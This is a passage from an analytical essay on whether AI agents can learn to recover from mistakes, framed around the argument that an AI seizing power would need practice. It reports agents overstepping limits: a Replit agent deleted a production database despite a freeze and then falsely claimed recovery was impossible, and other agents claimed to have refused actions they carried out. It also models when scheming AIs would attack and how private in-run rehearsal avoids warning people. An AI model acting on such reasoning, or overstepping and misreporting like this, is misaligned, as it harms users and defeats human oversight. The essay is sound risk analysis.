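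Schema corrects the agent's beliefs during a run, rather than its actions. Opus 4.7's false theory about teleporting could survive because nothing forced the model to test it against the whole history. In Schema, a failed prediction shows that the theory is wrong, possibly before it ruins a plan. The agent can also use the method for a kind of rehearsal that nobody else can observe.

With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official setup and 95.4% with Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the higher score counted. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and system designers can study them. These limits of the public games also apply to NVIDIA (2026), whose agent system reached 100% on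 them with Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA compares this with a 30% baseline, but that baseline comes from the private games.

Writing a program to model a setting works well when a few fixed rules determine everything that happens. In such a game, the agent can check its prediction exactly after every move, so a single wrong prediction shows that a rule is wrong. People are much harder to model this way because their behaviour rarely confirms or refutes a prediction so clearly.

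### How unfamiliar the games were

The models may have already seen games of the same type as the private games, though the games themselves were new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how developers could prepare a model for such a test without seeing it. The model generates and solves many similar tasks, a program checks the answers, and developers then train the model on the reasoning that worked. With millions of tasks, the training can cover the range of possible tasks so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a new one.

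The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles instead of games. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in the grid into colours without being told which number stood for which colour, so it had evidently seen such puzzles before.

Developers do not publish everything they train on, so outsiders can't tell how far the same thing explains the scores of late 2026. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, interviewed for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, attributed the low early scores partly to models that had trained heavily on programming and were weak on anything unfamiliar. If so, wider training may have raised the later scores, much as more varied tasks improved AdA. Specialised preparation does work. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's own competition with 72.56%, using a system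 that runs offline, while most of the large commercial models of early summer were below 10% in the official setup.

The design of the games would have helped even an agent with no relevant training. The first level is a tutorial, and the foundation discarded games that people could not learn. Most games take a person only a few minutes. Every move gets an immediate and truthful response, and an agent can restart a level it has lost. An agent trying to seize power would have no tutorial, and nobody has checked that seizing power can be learned at the first attempt. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, calls Astra's result impressive but expects many problems in open-ended work.

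The scores nevertheless make one version of the practice argument implausible, namely that agents with fixed weights cannot learn new rules during a run. In November 2026, several agents could learn new rules with about as little experience as people need, at least where the rules were simple and the feedback was accurate. This is much stronger evidence of learning than the repeated repairs in ReInBench.

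Long commercial games are a weaker test. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but players have published complete guides to that game, so a model may know the route before it starts.

### Multi-step cyber exercises

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured agents in a more relevant setting, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. The agent has to discover how the network is arranged as it goes along.

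The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The best run reached step 22. On a second exercise, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

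In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the company exercise in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. If every step were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would imply a 96.3% chance of completing each one, or a residual error rate of 3.7%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten attempts.

Most of what the agent encountered in these exercises was probably familiar, because company networks run common software that models learn well in training. The agent had to learn how familiar parts were arranged more than it had to learn new rules. The exercises therefore test whether an agent can keep track of a long plan while learning details, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can learn the rules.

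The exercises also had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off an alarm. A larger computing budget let an agent try more things until something worked. In a defended network, many of those extra attempts would give defenders another chance to notice the agent, so more computing power might help much less.

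## Is recovery a general skill or one that must itself be practised?

An agent that recovers well from errors may have learned to recover in general, or only from the kinds of error it met in training. If recovery is a general skill, an AI could get all the practice it needs for a seizure of power from failed software builds and cancelled flights. Developers would welcome that practice because it makes the agent more reliable. If recovery isn't a general skill, the AI would still need to practise recovering from the particular errors that arise when seizing power.

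Recovery could also carry over in part. Let T measure how much of the skill transfers:

T = (gain in recovery rate on new tasks) / (gain in recovery rate on practised tasks)

Suppose training raises the share of errors an agent corrects from 20% to 90% on the tasks it practised, and that without training it would also correct 20% on a new task. If it errs on 5% of steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps of the new task with no surviving error is as follows:

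| T | Share of errors corrected on the new task | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 10% |
| 0 | 20% | 2% |

On a long task, a recovery skill that transfers by half is worth little more than one that doesn't transfer at all.

### Practising on one's own mistakes

Showing a model wrong answers followed by right ones works badly as a way to teach it to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains why. In its experiments, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, the model solved a maths problem and then tried to correct its own answer.

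Before training in self-correction, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of the problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%. After training on pairs of wrong and right answers, it corrected 5.4% and spoiled 3.6%, so it had mainly learned to keep its first answers. When the training also included examples in which the first answer was already right, the model no longer corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones.

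Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is that a model can score well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, which teaches it nothing about correction. The other is that the examples contained mistakes the model made before this training, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and much worse at correcting its own new ones. Recovery failed to transfer even though the model and the type of problem stayed the same.

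The SCoRe method has the model practise on its own current mistakes, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In the first stage, training improves the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to those of the untrained model. This makes the model less likely to learn to repeat its first answer. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. SCoRe improved the effect of a second attempt by 15.6 percentage points in maths and 9.1 in programming. Revising had lowered the untrained model's maths score by 11.2 points, so a second attempt now raised the trained model's score by about four.

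### Learning from forks and loops

SCoRe taught models to correct answers, and newer methods teach agents to correct a course of action. Li and Cai (2026) began *ReflectPO* by measuring how often a small agent corrects its own errors without help. Qwen3-8B made an error on 19.5% of its steps and later corrected 18.7% of those errors. In 14.2% of the runs with errors, it corrected all of them. Duan and colleagues found much higher rates, but in larger models and on other tasks.

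ReflectPO then trains the agent as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times.
2. Software searches these runs for forks, where attempts that had been identical began to differ, and favours the forks where the choice made most difference to the result. It also searches each run for loops, where the agent repeated the same actions and got the same results.
3. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares a worse branch with a better one, or examines the loop, and writes a short hint.
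4. The software puts the simulated setting back to a saved state after the fork or loop, shows the agent the hint, and lets it continue to the end.
5. Training strengthens the new actions if the new ending beats the old one and weakens them if it is worse. The hint is missing from the text the agent learns from, so the agent has to learn to act as if it had thought of the hint itself.

In one training task, the agent had to approve or reject customer reviews in an online shop, and it declared the job finished with one review still pending. The hint was to check whether the reviewer's account was active and decide accordingly. The run's score rose from 0.75 to 0.92.

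ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4. Li and Cai added the parts of the method one at a time and found that ordinary reinforcement learning contributed 1.7 points, assigning credit more finely to individual actions 1.9, and the recovery runs 2.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the recovery rate, and ReflectPO raised it by only 2.5 percentage points. The trained agent still failed to correct about four errors in five, but it made fewer errors. Much of the benefit of practising recovery was therefore a lower error rate, which any kind of practice provides.

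### Learning from other agents' failures

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the training faults in *Agent-Reflex* from real failures. They ran agents on nine existing benchmarks, collected 24,510 errors returned by tools, and sorted them into eight types, such as an unavailable server, a refused permission or a timeout. They then built 557 simulated services modelled on widely used ones, including hotel booking and academic search, and replaced about one tool result in five with a fault.

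Nine models attempted the same tasks in these services. An analysing model compared successful runs with failed ones to extract 1,170 rules for avoiding and repairing errors. One rule for the hotel service is to treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment.

Qwen3-8B then practised while able to see the rules. It resumed some failed runs from just before the first mistake, restarted others from the beginning, and continued others after a simulated user pointed out what was wrong. The runs that then succeeded became training examples, with the rules removed. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the agent attempted each task eight times, two of them with faults. It received a reward for success, and a copy of the model that could see the rules also scored each of its choices.

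The table compares the result with other ways of improving the same model. Reflexion has the agent write notes on its failures, and ExpeL retrieves lessons from earlier tasks; neither changes the weights. Agent-R trains on repaired versions of failed runs. Agent-World trains in many kinds of simulated settings but does not focus on recovery.

| Agent (all based on Qwen3-8B) | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | Average of five benchmarks |
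|---|---|---|---|
| No extra method | 11.4% | 26.2% | 40.2% |
| Reflexion | 6.8% | 34.5% | 44.7% |
| ExpeL | 7.3% | 33.6% | 37.9% |
| Agent-R | 7.3% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| Agent-World | 14.5% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5% | 62.1% | 58.6% |

VitaBench has the longest tasks of the five benchmarks, and on it Reflexion and ExpeL did worse than the model they were meant to improve. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because the model that failed also writes the critique. If a tool returns a wrong value that looks normal, nothing in the trace contradicts the failed plan, so the critique tends to restate it. This explanation must be incomplete, since both methods helped on τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service.

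Agent-R was trained to correct itself, but on average it did no better than the untrained model, which suggests that recovery training may not transfer automatically. However, Dong and colleagues had to rebuild Agent-R because no version of the size they needed was available, and their copy may be weaker than the original.

Agent-World's success rate rose by an average of 13.4 points without any recovery training, compared with 18.4 points for Agent-Reflex. Broad practice at ordinary tasks may therefore bring most of the benefit, though an agent can also succeed more often by making fewer mistakes, without getting better at recovering from them.

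### How close the tests were to the training

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) achieved the most striking rise in recovery with *PALADIN*. They inserted tool faults into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each, which gave them over 50,000 training examples. When something goes wrong, the trained agent also looks up the most similar fault in a bank of more than 55 typical ones and follows the response recommended there. The recovery rate of an agent built on Gemma-3-12B rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract also gives 89.86%, apparently a slip).

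Training accounts for only part of this. Without the bank, the trained agent recovered from 61.4% of faults. An agent without this training, but with a checker that could usually consult a list of suitable responses, recovered from 76.3%. So being told what to do about a known fault seems to have helped more than practice did. Such a list is useful for an agent that books flights, but nobody could write one for a task that nobody has attempted.

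The test faults were also very close to the training faults. Both came from the same seven categories, and GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools in the test and graded the answers. Vuddanti and colleagues describe a further test on faults missing from the bank, but 11 of the 12 results they report for it match the main test to a tenth of a percentage point. They are probably the main results repeated, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar faults.

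The trained agent retained 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it had not seen. If this figure applies to the Gemma agent, and an untrained agent does equally badly on new and familiar tools, T is about 0.93. That is high, but the categories of fault were the same as in training. The agent's general repair habits carried over to the new tools, and most of the remaining errors involved details specific to each tool, such as how to log in or get the next page of results.

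Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, give a clearer example of a test containing something the training left out. They broke correct tool calls by putting them in the wrong order, repeating a call, choosing the wrong tool or corrupting an argument. Three models practised diagnosing each fault and making the right call. On a separate benchmark of multi-turn tasks, success rose from 11.0% to 14.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and by two to five points for the other two. All three models had their smallest relative gains on tasks where a tool they needed was missing. Every training example had a correct call, so the models had never practised recognising when none was available.

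*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) studies backtracking in puzzles. In one, a model must find its way through a hidden network and sees only the exits from its current position, so a wrong turn may look fine for several moves. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 3.8% of these puzzles after training on 300 examples of successful routes. The researchers then let the model explore and used its dead ends as training examples, with going back to the fork where it had gone wrong as the correct move. After this training it solved 76.5%, in fewer than half as many steps. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the same method raised success from 29% to 50%. The Blocksworld training puzzles had solutions of at most 16 actions and the test included solutions of around 40, so the skill may carry over to longer problems of the same kind.

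A model trained only on successful attempts learns very little about recovery, which matters because records of human work mostly contain finished products. But Beresnev and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same puzzle, so they did not check whether a model that had learned to backtrack in the network puzzle would also backtrack in Blocksworld. In every puzzle, they could use an exact checker to detect when the model had failed. They warn that the method may not transfer to problems where checking is weaker, slower or ambiguous.

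### New faults and new settings

Agent-Reflex faced a harder test of transfer in AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark that inserts its own selection of faults into settings the agent had not trained in. Faults or confusing users threw the untrained model off course in 56.1% of runs, compared with 44.8% for EnvScaler, an agent with broad training in simulated settings but none in recovery, and 28.5% for Agent-Reflex. If the effects simply add up, broad training alone accounts for about two fifths of the improvement.

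The most encouraging evidence that recovery is a general skill comes from the types of fault. All eight types used in training produce some kind of visible error. The test also included misleading and incomplete results that look normal, and these were the tool faults on which Agent-Reflex had its clearest lead over both other agents. In other tests, such silent failures were the hardest to notice. An agent that learns to suspect them by practising on visible errors has learned something quite general.

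Other explanations are possible, however. The rules that Agent-Reflex learned from cover more than the inserted faults. Some deal with silent errors, such as mixing up rooms from different hotel searches, so the agent had practised on those too. One of the benchmarks that supplied the training faults also belongs to the same family as τ²-Bench, one of the two test settings.

A higher score under faults can also come from being better at the task. On τ²-Bench, the untrained model's success rate fell from 26.2% without faults to 20.2% with them, and Agent-Reflex's fell from 62.1% to 45.9%, so each kept about three quarters of its normal score. On VitaBench, the untrained model kept 39% of its score and Agent-Reflex kept 70%. By this measure, the training made the agent more robust on VitaBench but not on τ²-Bench. The score under faults is stricter, which exaggerates every fall.

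Li and Cai's results are just as uneven. They trained ReflectPO in synthetic settings and tested it on other researchers' benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 32% to 46% on τ²-Bench's airline tasks but stayed at about 25% on its telecom tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 14% to 26% on telecom but did not change on airline. If the agent had learned a general skill, both models should have improved on both sets of tasks, though some of the variation is surely chance.

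The best evidence for broad transfer may still be Tsui's small model, which improved at maths after training on corrections that were mostly about other things. But the model already had the knowledge to fix the planted errors. Transfer of that kind makes an agent more likely to reconsider its work, without helping it decide what to do next in a situation it doesn't understand.

None of these studies measured recovery on both practised and unpractised tasks, before and after training, as estimating T requires. They also all used small models. If recovery improves with model size and varied practice, as AdA's ability to adapt did, results from models with 8 billion parameters would understate how well recovery transfers in the largest models.

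### What coding and computer use leave out

The largest models may already be getting all the practice at recovery they need. An agent learning to program meets failing tests, missing files and misleading documentation, and one learning to use a computer meets frozen pages and buttons that have moved. If training rewards only the final result, it still reinforces every recovery that led there, and nobody has to label the errors. This would explain why newer models get stuck in loops less often and why reasoning models have small blind spots.

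Li and Cai's experiment is some evidence against this, since ordinary reinforcement learning made their agent err less often without making it recover more often. But the experiment used a small model and about 2,500 tasks. The companies that build the strongest models can train on far more tasks, and their training may teach recovery better.

A stronger doubt concerns the kind of errors in such training. A server timeout involves no deception, and earlier requests don't affect how the server responds to the next one, so PALADIN's list of responses recommends waiting and retrying after most temporary failures, and stopping after three or four attempts. The same habit could be disastrous with people. An official who has refused a bribe may report a second offer, and an investigator may have caused the "fault" to see what the agent does next. In such cases, practice at recovery would make the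 agent worse, because it would apply a well-learned response to a situation that only looks familiar.

Some training includes models that play people. The simulated customer in ReflectPO's training is told to stick to the facts of its scenario, reveal information when asked, and end the conversation once the agent has met its request. It has no reason to deceive the agent. The simulated users in Agent-Reflex's training are a little harder to handle because they sometimes give vague hints or deliberately wrong advice, which teaches the agent to check what it is told. Even these users don't try to catch the agent, and they remember nothing after the task ends.

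Agents can learn to deal with simulated customers, but practice in other settings doesn't always help. In τ²-Bench, the agent and the customer can both change the same records, so the agent must track what the customer has done. Li and Cai tested Fission-GRPO, an existing method that trains agents to recover from failed tool calls. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on a benchmark of tool use from 41.8% to 45.4%, but lowered its success on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks from 24.8% to 14.9%. The recovery training probably didn't cause the drop, since the same kind of reinforcement learning without it lowered success to 12.3%. In Dong and colleagues' tests, by contrast, success on the telecom tasks rose from 18.0% to 50.9% with Agent-World and 71.9% with Agent-Reflex. Those two agents may have improved because they had practised in a wider range of settings.

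Hostile institutions are harder to include in training. Reinforcement learning needs a setting that the developer can reset thousands of times and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. A simulated police force can provide both, but a model generates its behaviour, so an agent could become very good at outwitting the simulation, which may differ from real police. Training against other AIs that also learn would at least provide opponents that adapt. Developers have legitimate reasons to build such training, because companies want agents that can negotiate, detect fraud and defend networks against intruders. An AI could therefore practise recovering from setbacks in a conflict without anyone, including the AI, intending to prepare it for one.

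## Which mistakes leave no second chance?

An agent can correct a mistake only if it can still complete the task afterward. Fixing a wrong airport code in a search form takes a few seconds, but *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a single irreversible action early in a task can limit every later correction. An agent has no second chance if it has destroyed something the task needs, has too little time left, or has alerted an opponent who can now stop it.

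### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because people who read it still know what it said.

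Undoing a change can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a text file, they recovered the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. Merging the two versions reversed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If the edits overlapped, the merge stopped without overwriting anything, so the mistake remained. The longer an agent takes to notice a mistake, the more likely the repair is to erase other people's later work or be blocked by it.

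Many actions available to agents are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue covers 536 tools that existing services offer to agents. It rates 333 as essentially read-only and puts 115 of the other 203 in its most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are rough. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and the reviewed ratings matched the catalogue's in only 75 cases. Where they differed, the review usually rated the action as harder to undo.

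An agent's beliefs are much easier to reset than the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, while it can only partly restore the world. But resetting the agent alone would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed.

### Rewinding the agent and its files

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that resets the agent and its files together. Each time the model makes a decision, the software saves a checkpoint

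dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

where c is the agent's context and s is the state of its files. An agent that thinks it is stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what it tried and why that failed. The software then restores the files and the context to the chosen point and adds the note. Everything else about the abandoned attempt disappears from the agent's view.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program returned the first requirement the work had failed. A run ended in failure once the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

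| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carries on, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewinds to a checkpoint of its choice | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a program that reads astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. When the agent carried on, it made new broken files that behaved correctly, but their contents did not match the originals. When it started again, it got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and 26 restarts did not produce a complete solution. When it could rewind, it returned to just before it ran the tool, kept its repairs, used the right setting and passed.

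A partial rewind can be worse than none. When the software restored GPT-5.4's context but not the files, the context no longer matched the files, and the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when the agent carried on without rewinding. Restoring both but leaving out the note gave 51.2%, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

AgentRewind needs a controlled environment because it restores only one folder of files and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. It also relied on a program to alert the agent when its work was wrong. Even under these conditions, when agents continued from 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure, they completed the task in only 30% of cases with rewinding, compared with 8% without it.

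### Undo functions in everyday use

Commercial agents already have functions for resuming a crashed run or undoing an edit. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public reports of people using such functions in 38 agent systems in everyday use, and also looked at 12 research systems. The search found 128 reports, none of them about the research systems. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

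Functions that restore an earlier state had the worst record. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one report out of 27, and undoing the agent's changes in one out of 15. A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another tool, Kilo Code, the undo function reversed the main agent's edits but left those of its subagents in place.

Hapuarachchi warns that these figures are not failure rates. The study is good evidence of how recovery fails but poor evidence of how often, because for 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users comes from GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something has broken. If an undo function works 90% of the time, and people report one failure in five but only one success in 500, just 8% of the reports will describe a success.

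Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. They let the person in charge work out what had happened and fix it.

None of the 38 systems had a built-in way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems, such as by automatically refunding a mistaken charge. Three of the research systems did, but only on benchmarks. An agent can issue a refund without such a function if it realises that one is due.

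### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The fullest account comes from SaaStr itself. After nine days of work, when some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live database and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

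The agent then said recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and got the data back, according to the posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). A Replit spokesperson also told IT Brew (2026) that checkpoints had reversed the deletion.

SaaStr blames the false statement partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. But The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent could perhaps have discovered this by looking for the guide or trying a rollback.

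In this case the agent acknowledged the error, at least when Lemkin questioned it, and knew which commands had caused the damage. It failed to repair the damage because it wrongly believed that repair was impossible. A mistake that an agent wrongly believes to be permanent harms its plan as much as a permanent one. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim, but an agent working alone has nobody to challenge it.

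Nine months later, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar at the software company PocketOS. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held both the live database and the backups. Railway, which hosted the data, at first seemed unable to recover it but later restored it, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

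In both cases, someone other than the agent recovered the data, Lemkin in one and Railway in the other. An AI trying to seize power could not expect the people around it to help repair its mistakes.

### Whether agents check before an irreversible step

An agent that recognises an irreversible step in advance can take extra care over it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, when there are two reservations under that name and the agent cannot reverse a cancellation. In one version, the search tool showed one reservation but reported two matches. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs, compared with six when the tool listed both reservations.

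The newest models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did far better. Whenever the tool mentioned a second match, they looked it up, and they never acted without knowing which match the user meant. But when the tool gave no hint of one, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

No agent could have done better in that last version without hesitating more when there was only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that if two situations look identical to an agent whatever it looks up, then until it asks the user it is equally likely to act in both, however good its judgement.

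The option to undo an action can make agents less careful. Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite a mention of a second match, and 11 of them told the user about the second match in at most half of those runs, so the user often had no reason to ask for a reversal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

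Recognising a dangerous step does not always stop an agent from taking it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its analysis of the model's internal workings suggests that the model is aware at the time that it is overstepping. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as ones that lose data.

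### When time runs out

Every correction takes time, and restoring a checkpoint does not recover that time. Suppose a plan has 100 steps of one hour each. Each step has a 5% chance of an error, and the agent can repair any error in three hours. If the schedule has ten spare hours, the agent has time for only three repairs, and its chance of finishing on time is 26%. With 20 spare hours the chance is 77%, and with 30 it is 99%. An agent that can repair everything may therefore still fail if its schedule is tight. A well-practised agent that errs on 0.5% of steps would almost always finish on time with only ten spare hours.

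AgentRewind's results do not account for this, because Zhuang and colleagues set no limits on time or number of steps. More time is not always enough, though. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, most agents recovered less often when allowed more recovery steps.

The chance to undo an action can also expire. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. An agent can reverse such a deletion if it notices the mistake within that time, but probably not later.

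### When an opponent finds out

People who discover an AI's attempt to seize power can change passwords, shut down computers and warn others. The rest of the AI's plan may depend on secrecy, and the AI may not realise that people have found out. If surveillance leaves no sign, then by the same reasoning as in the reservation test, the AI takes the same risks whether or not people are watching.

Some writers on AI risk expect this to work in people's favour, because flawed AIs would attack too early and give a warning. In a simple model of the argument, 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to seize power, and each will attack when it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. It actually takes ten years to reach that point. The AIs' estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, on average after 3.5 years. With ten AIs the first attack comes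 after 6.9 years, and with three after 8.3. If the first attack fails, people will start to look for the other plotters.

In the model, the AIs' errors are independent, but AIs with similar training probably make similar mistakes. If half of the variance in their estimates is shared, the first of the 1,000 AIs attacks after 5.4 years on average, which is still much too early. Rapid progress could reverse the result. If the earliest AIs need 100 years to prepare, while those built 50 years later need only one and can judge this accurately, the later ones attack first, and on time. If the earliest AIs need 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again.

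However, a failed attack might not serve as a warning. People could mistake it for ordinary malware or a software fault, and a clumsy one might convince them that AIs are harmless. After the widely reported Replit deletion, Replit moved quickly to separate test data from live data, but an agent at another company still deleted live data while working in a test environment. But a deliberate attack would be a much stronger warning than a database accident, and a series of increasingly competent attacks would be hard to ignore.

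Another reply is that a sensible AI would wait until it was ready. Whether waiting pays depends on how fast its chances improve and how likely it is to lose its opportunity. Let q be its chance of success now, q′ its chance in a year, and λ the probability that it loses the opportunity before then. It should wait if

(1 − λ)q′ > q

Suppose λ is 30%. An AI with a 10% chance of success that expects 15% next year should wait, since 0.7 × 15% is 10.5%. An AI with a 60% chance that expects 70% next year should attack now, since waiting would lower its chance to 49%. An AI that is willing to wait will therefore avoid hopeless attempts, but even a perfectly rational one may attack when it has a 40% chance of failing. It might also decide that no attack is worth the risk and bargain with people instead.

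This assumes the AI estimates its chances well. Some people expect any AI with a real chance of success to be rational enough to do that. Others doubt it, because an AI could understand the world well and still misjudge how its own goals will change.

An attack by an AI can be a disaster for people even if it fails. For example, a virus released to wipe out humanity could fall short of that goal and still kill 100,000 people. The failure might also prompt other AIs to attack at once, before people could tighten security. Skill at self-correction could add to the damage, since an agent that keeps repairing a doomed plan does harm for longer than one that gives up at the first setback.

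### Practice inside the run

An agent about to take an irreversible step can often practise it first. It can do a dry run, in which a program reports what a command would do without doing it. It can try the step on a test copy, simulate the outcome, or try several versions in parallel and keep the best.

Rewinding is also a form of practice, because it undoes the results of abandoned attempts. The rise in GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% is therefore evidence that both practice and correction are valuable. But the practice happened within a single run, and nobody outside needed to see it. An AI could rehearse the software parts of a plan in the same way without giving people the warning that the practice argument relies on.

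Such practice is safe only if it is separate from the live system. A database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still call a function that changes something, so Waghmare and Sufi do not accept the word as proof that a command is harmless. Replit now gives each published app its own live database, so that work in the editor doesn't directly change live data. The PocketOS agent deleted the live data from within a test environment.

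Parallel attempts help only if they turn out differently. Zhuang and colleagues ran each of 656 combinations of task, model and strategy three times. In 74.7% of them, all three runs succeeded or all three failed, so one run would have done as well as three. More runs would have uncovered more differences, but 100 simultaneous first tries would help an AI only if its plans differed by more than chance.

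A simulation is more useful the better the agent can predict the results of its actions. Models can do this very well in a game with fixed rules, as Zeng and colleagues showed by having models write programs for ARC-AGI-3. They are less reliable with ordinary software. When an AI helped Waghmare and Sufi rate tools, it classed a browser's search function as changing nothing because it missed an option for naming an output file.

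Trying to predict harm can also make an agent less likely to complete its task. When a second model had to judge every action before GPT-5.4 could take it, the success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. The second model was very small, and a larger one would probably block fewer useful actions.

All of this evidence concerns software, which an agent can copy and reset, unlike a particular general or central bank. An AI could message 1,000 strangers to learn what persuades people on average, as advertisers do, and it could study how officials have handled past emergencies. But the people who matter most to its plan may not react like the average stranger, and testing their reactions could alert them. A simulation of those people would contain only what the AI already believed about them. Testers have a similar difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's exercises reproduced a company's network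 but not the people who would defend it.
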